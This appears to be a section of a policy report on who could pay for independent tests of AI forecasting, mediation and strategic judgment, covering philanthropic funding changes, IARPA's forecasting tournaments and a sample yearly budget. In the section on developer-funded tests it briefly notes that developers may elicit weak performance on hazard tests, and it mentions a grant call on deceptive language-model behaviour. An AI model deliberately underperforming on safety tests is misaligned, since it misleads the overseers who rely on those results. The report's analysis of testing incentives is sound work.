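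A track record may not be enough for people to trust and adopt an AI system. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), trust and adoption depend on a shared understanding of why AI systems behave as they do. A tenant who knows that a model has a settlement rate of 65% still doesn't know why its proposal would have her give up £200. She may care more about being able to reject the proposal or ask for a human.

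The reply is more convincing for mediation than for forecasting. Forecasters have had public scores for years without winning over most governments, so another score may change little. AI mediators have no comparable record from real disputes, so nobody knows how people would respond to such a record.

After its first trial, the service could test whether seeing earlier results makes people more willing to use the AI mediator. It would invite new pairs to use the mediator and show a random half of them how earlier cases turned out. With about 175 pairs in each half, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of pairs who accept. If acceptance rose that much, publishing test results would be a way to build trust. If it barely changed, the service might do better to spend its next grant on human supervisors and a right of appeal than on more tests.

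## Who could pay for the missing tests

Forecasting contests and mediation trials need money every year, because testers have to repeat them as new models come out. Until early 2026, the most likely source was Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy. It had already paid for much of the private testing of AI forecasting, and it was inviting proposals for more when it decided to close the fund responsible for this work.

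### The end of a forecasting fund

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* planned $8–10 million in grants for AI forecasting and "sound reasoning". A typical project would get $100,000 to $1 million and last six months to two years. The call touched on all three coordination skills but gave priority to forecasting. It also invited tools for scenario planning and war games, and "arbitrators" that would help people with opposing views communicate, for example by suggesting bets between them. These arbitrators would still fall some way short of drafting a water agreement that two towns will sign.

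Coefficient Giving also wanted tests, and was openly interested in benchmarks of relevance, which would measure whether AI forecasting tools help with real decisions. Anyone proposing another test of forecasting accuracy had to show that it would improve on ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests. The philanthropy hoped that published, regularly updated results on sound reasoning would start a "race to the top" among developers. It had considered the risk that such projects would speed up AI in general and thought this unlikely to outweigh the benefits, partly because the sums were modest. The modest sums also limit how much the grants could have sped up coordination skills.

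Applications closed on February 6, 2026. On February 25, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of the proposals than it had planned. The fund became inactive on March 30, although Coefficient Giving still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as the one for advanced AI. Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice. A general shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason, since it directed over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history.

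The main testers of AI forecasting had some protection from the closure. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, received $10.08 million over three years in February 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025). That money should last until about early 2028. Two smaller grants for testing language models came from the philanthropy's budget for AI risk, which continued after the Forecasting Fund closed. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* describes one of $532,400 for contests between models and people, and its *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* describes one of $100,000 for work on a benchmark.

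Metaculus has more funding to lose. Open Philanthropy lists three grants for developing the Metaculus platform, of $5.5 million, $3 million and $2.75 million, all from its forecasting budget. Together they are about 21 times the grant for the contests. A funder that pays only for contests relies on someone else to keep the platform running.

Smaller groups were less able to absorb a loss of funding. The forecaster Nuño Sempere reported in April that a grant related to his newsletter would not be renewed (Sempere, 2026, *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*). QURI, a small non-profit that builds software for making estimates, has stopped developing new tools. Its founder writes in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that two large funders took an interest in this kind of work, but both closed their programs fairly quickly.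 The founder was also leaving for a job at Google DeepMind, so money was only part of the reason.

### Whether forecasting has earned its funding

Some people were glad the fund closed. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The essay argues that this should have produced visible results by now, as spending on malaria nets has, and points out that most of the money went to platforms and tools. If forecasts were very useful, donors would presumably spend more on answering important questions.

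The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replies in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute's work has informed AI companies' safety policies and senior American security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. The chief executive adds that ForecastBench attracted interest from senior national security officials, and that the institute talks with the American testing center and the British science ministry. Outsiders can't check these claims, though they may well be true, and the chief executive acknowledges having an interest in the answer.

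The criticism is stronger against paying for forecasts than against paying to test AI forecasters. A test can be worth its cost even if it shows that the forecasts are bad, because a ministry that was relying on them can stop. The criticism does apply to tests whose results nobody uses, and the American government has already paid for several years of such tests.

### The tournaments American intelligence paid for

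The closest precedent for official testing of a coordination skill comes from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* describes the program of that name, which ran from 2010 to 2015 and sought better ways to "elicit, weight, and combine" the judgments of many analysts. The program was also meant to cover conditional forecasts, which AI systems have handled less well than ordinary ones.

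An American government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, describes how the tournament worked:

1. Five research teams recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year on political, economic and social events.
2. Each team combined its volunteers' answers however it liked and sent in forecasts every day.
3. An independent evaluator scored the forecasts with the Brier score once the outcomes were known.
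4. The evaluator compared each team with the others and with a benchmark, the simple average of a separate group's forecasts. The target was to beat the state of the art by more than 50%.

After two years, the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was about 70% better than the benchmark, a larger improvement than the other four teams' combined. Its algorithm gave more weight to people with good records and then made the combined forecast more extreme. If the average was 70% but the most accurate forecasters were confident, the algorithm might raise it to 90%. A one-hour online class also made individuals about 10% more accurate. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that the tournament covered 500 questions and collected over a million forecasts.

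IARPA kept funding forecasting research for several years. In 2018 it offered prizes for forecasts that were accurate and early, as ODNI's *IARPA Announces the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge to Improve Crowdsourced Forecasts* describes. Its next large program combined human forecasters with statistical models. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* reports that 1,085 users forecast 398 questions. The combination was 10% more accurate than the human-only baseline, according to IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the government, helped with the testing. The program finished in May 2020, before modern language models could forecast well.

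Much of this design would suit AI models. The teams could be AI developers, and the independent evaluator and published target could stay the same. Four of the five original teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough volunteers, because forecasting took each person about an hour a week. Using models would mostly remove that problem.

The harder problem was getting anyone to use the results. Alongside ACE, intelligence officials ran a prediction market on their classified network, where 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. These were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) gives one official's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market. The National Intelligence Council managed the market for a while and then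 handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders thought running a permanent service was outside a research agency's job. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about how such projects could become permanent, and sorted their answers by the obstacles they implied. Many answers fitted more than one category. Sixty percent concerned bureaucratic politics, such as analysts' fear that a crowd would devalue their expertise, 56% concerned officials' lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and 48% concerned ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% concerned difficulty of use or lack of transparency. The researchers chose people who knew the projects, so the sample may not represent intelligence staff in general.

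A new official test would mostly reduce ignorance, the third of these obstacles. Better scores won't persuade an analyst who fears being replaced or a minister who doesn't reason in percentages.

*Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that American intelligence restart crowd forecasting through an existing research center, such as MITRE's or RAND's, and have officials from the agencies that will use the forecasts help write the questions. IARPA had picked questions that were quick to write and easy to score, but often less relevant to policy. The memo also recommends presenting the forecasts as a supplement to analysts' work, which might make analysts less hostile to them.

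### Six kinds of payer

| Payer | Motive | Independence from developers | Capacity | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institutes | Informing policy and protecting security | Good, but they rely on developers for early access | £60 million a year planned in Britain; $10 million in the US | Hazard tests; British persuasion experiments |
| Intelligence and foreign-policy agencies | Better warnings and advice | Good, but results may stay secret | Large | IARPA's tournaments |
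| UN and other international bodies | Settling disputes between members | Good, but members may object to results | Limited, and members must agree | OECD ratings of AI; shared guidance on testing |
| Philanthropies | Reducing catastrophic risk | Mixed, since some donors work at AI companies | Over $1 billion a year at Coefficient Giving | ForecastBench and Metaculus |
| AI developers | Better products and publicity | Poor | Very large | Google DeepMind's mediation experiment |
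| Commercial users of forecasts | Profit | Good, but they gain by keeping results private | Large | Prediction markets |

Foreign ministries and intelligence agencies have the best motive to pay, because they would make better decisions if they knew which model to trust. They also have the questions and the records of past disputes. But a test they keep secret would not speed up work on mediation tools or inform anyone outside government, so they are better suited to funding tests of their own advisers than to funding a public benchmark.

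UN envoys mediate wars, and two hostile governments might accept an AI mediator tested by the UN more readily than one tested by Washington or London. The UN would probably be slow, though, because a member that disliked a result could hold up the next round of tests. The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could move faster if they agreed on a method and shared the cost.

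Commercial users already pay a lot for forecasts. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* puts trading on prediction markets at about $500 billion a year, though much of it concerns basketball and the price of bitcoin. Private buyers are unlikely to pay for the missing tests, because traders have little reason to publish which AI forecasts best, and the market failure that affects hazard tests also affects mediation between towns.

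Other philanthropies have money but have mostly requested proposals for other kinds of work. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), from a data institute at Ohio State University, lists four calls that Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, had open in March 2026. The largest offered $5 million or more for research on understanding and controlling risks from advanced AI, with a deadline of May 17. Another offered $300,000 to $1 million for detecting and steering deceptive behavior in language models, with a deadline of May 26. The other two concerned computer hardware and the behavior of materials. A Coefficient Giving call on AI governance, also titled *Request for Proposals*, came closer to covering the missing tests. It included "international coordination" and "strategic analysis", with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and a January deadline. But those terms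 describe work for people who study AI policy, so a proposal to test how well AI does such work would have been unusual.

More money will probably come from employees of AI companies. *Closing the LTFF, spending down funds, and a new AI fund*, by a manager of a long-running AI safety fund, reports strong interest in how to spend billions of dollars from these employees. Such donors could easily afford tests of coordination skills. But an employee who still owns shares in an AI company gains if that company's models score well, so the money should go through a fund that the donor doesn't control.

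### When a developer pays for its own test

AI developers could easily pay for everything in this field, but they also have the most to gain from a particular result. A developer usually wants a low score on a hazard test, because a high one may delay a release, so it is tempted not to try hard enough to get the model's best performance. It usually wants a high score on a mediation test, because it can advertise one, so it is tempted to train the model on similar disputes, or to run the test many times and publish the best result.

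A developer that pays for several tests and publishes only the best result can mislead people even if every test is honest. Suppose a model settles 60% of disputes, and its developer pays five laboratories to test it on 150 disputes each. Each result has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The best of the five will be about 4.7 points too high on average, so the developer will typically report about 65%.

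Paying also gives a developer influence over testers. A testing laboratory that depends on one customer may worry about losing the contract, and may choose the more flattering of two reasonable scoring rules without faking any results. Readers can't easily tell when this has happened.

A shared fee would avoid most of these problems. Each developer would pay a fixed amount to a public body, however its models scored. The body would choose the testers and publish every result under a plan announced beforehand. Developers would still have some influence if they could refuse access to their models, but the testers could buy ordinary access to any model on public sale. Buying access works better for testing coordination skills than for testing hazards, because tests of skills such as mediation can wait until after a model's release.

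### A budget for one year

Most of the cost of a good test comes from paying people. An estimate from early 2026 covered fifty new software tasks of 32 hours each, with two specialists attempting every task to set a human baseline. This would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, or more than $312 an hour, not including the cost of writing the tasks. At that rate, the same baseline for eight-hour tasks would cost about $250,000.

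The sketch below covers all three skills for a year, with ten models tested on mediation and strategy. The number of disputes comes from the trial of rental deposits, and the prize money matches what Metaculus offers. The other quantities and prices are assumptions chosen to be plausible.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasting** | | **$425,000** |
| Writing and scoring questions | 200 questions at $500 | $100,000 |
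| Professional forecasters | Ten people, one hour per question, $75 an hour | $150,000 |
| Prizes for outside developers | Same as Metaculus | $175,000 |
| **Mediation** | | **$490,000** |
| Trial with real disputes | 340 disputes at $1,000 | $340,000 |
| Simulated disputes | 1,000 for each of ten models, at $5 | $50,000 |
| Professional mediators on simulated disputes | 50 disputes, two mediators each, four hours, $250 an hour | $100,000 |
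| **Strategic judgment** | | **$625,000** |
| New scenarios | 100 at $3,000 | $300,000 |
| Expert baseline | 50 scenarios, two experts each, eight hours, $312.50 an hour | $250,000 |
| Checking for errors and bias | 100 answers from each of ten models, at $75 | $75,000 |
| **Permanent staff** | Six people at $200,000, including overhead | **$1,200,000** |
| **Reserve** | 20% of the above | **$548,000** |
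| **Total** | | **$3,288,000** |

The total of about $3.3 million is close to the $3.36 million a year that Open Philanthropy granted to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute does much more than run a benchmark, but the comparison suggests this rough estimate isn't absurdly low.

Two assumptions affect the total most. If each real dispute cost $3,000, perhaps because many landlords refused to take part, the total would rise to about $4.1 million. If the strategy scenarios took experts 32 hours each, it would rise to about $4.2 million, and with both changes to about $5 million. The budget also pays for only one real mediation trial a year, which can test one model. The other nine models would have only simulated results, which would mean little until testers had compared simulations with real disputes.

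The European Commission's hazard tender offered a single sum of €9.08 million for six contracts, or about $10.4 million at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. If the contractors spent it over three years, that would be about $3.5 million a year, nearly the same as the yearly budget in the sketch. On that assumption, a program for all three coordination skills would cost about as much as one fairly small official hazard program.

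The same amount would take about 4% of the British institute's planned yearly budget but a third of the American center's, so the American center would need new money. Split equally, the cost would be about $330,000 for each member of the International Network, or about $275,000 for each of the twelve developers that METR listed as having safety frameworks in 2025.

A funder with less money could start with forecasting. The forecasting items, two staff members and the reserve come to just under $1 million a year. Forecasting would be the easiest part to defend, but it is already the skill that private groups test best. For about the same price, the funder could instead run the mediation tests, which nobody else is running.

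### New tasks for an existing program

The sketch assumes an organization that already has offices, lawyers, secure computers and agreements with developers. A new body would have to acquire all of these. If it needed fifteen permanent staff instead of six, the yearly total would rise to about $5.4 million. It would also probably spend much of its first year hiring and negotiating access.

One American program, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, is already designed to take on outside tasks. An organization can supply its own data, and NIST measures how well submitted models perform on it, keeps the data from developers, and publishes the results. NIST will accept only "a very limited number" of additional tests in the first phase, but it plans to accept many more later. A foreign ministry could supply scenarios that test whether a model's advice changes when the countries' names are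 swapped.

AITE would suit some tests better than others. It treats data as controlled but unclassified, so a ministry couldn't submit its secret records. Developers also volunteer their models, so one whose model mediates poorly might not take part. A live mediation trial would fit better at the British institute, which already runs large experiments on conversation. Ministries' forecasting questions could go to the existing private contests.

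The main argument for a new body is that an existing one may neglect work outside its main purpose. If the British institute had to cut its budget after a serious cyberattack, a mediation trial would be an obvious thing to drop. IARPA's prediction market had a related problem when its managers decided that running a permanent service wasn't their job. A funder can reduce this risk without founding a new body by committing several years of money that the host can't spend on other tests.

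Finding a user before testing starts would also help. A city could agree to offer AI mediation for rental deposit disputes if a model settled at least as many as the city's human mediators and leaked no secrets. A funder could make the second year's money depend on such an agreement.
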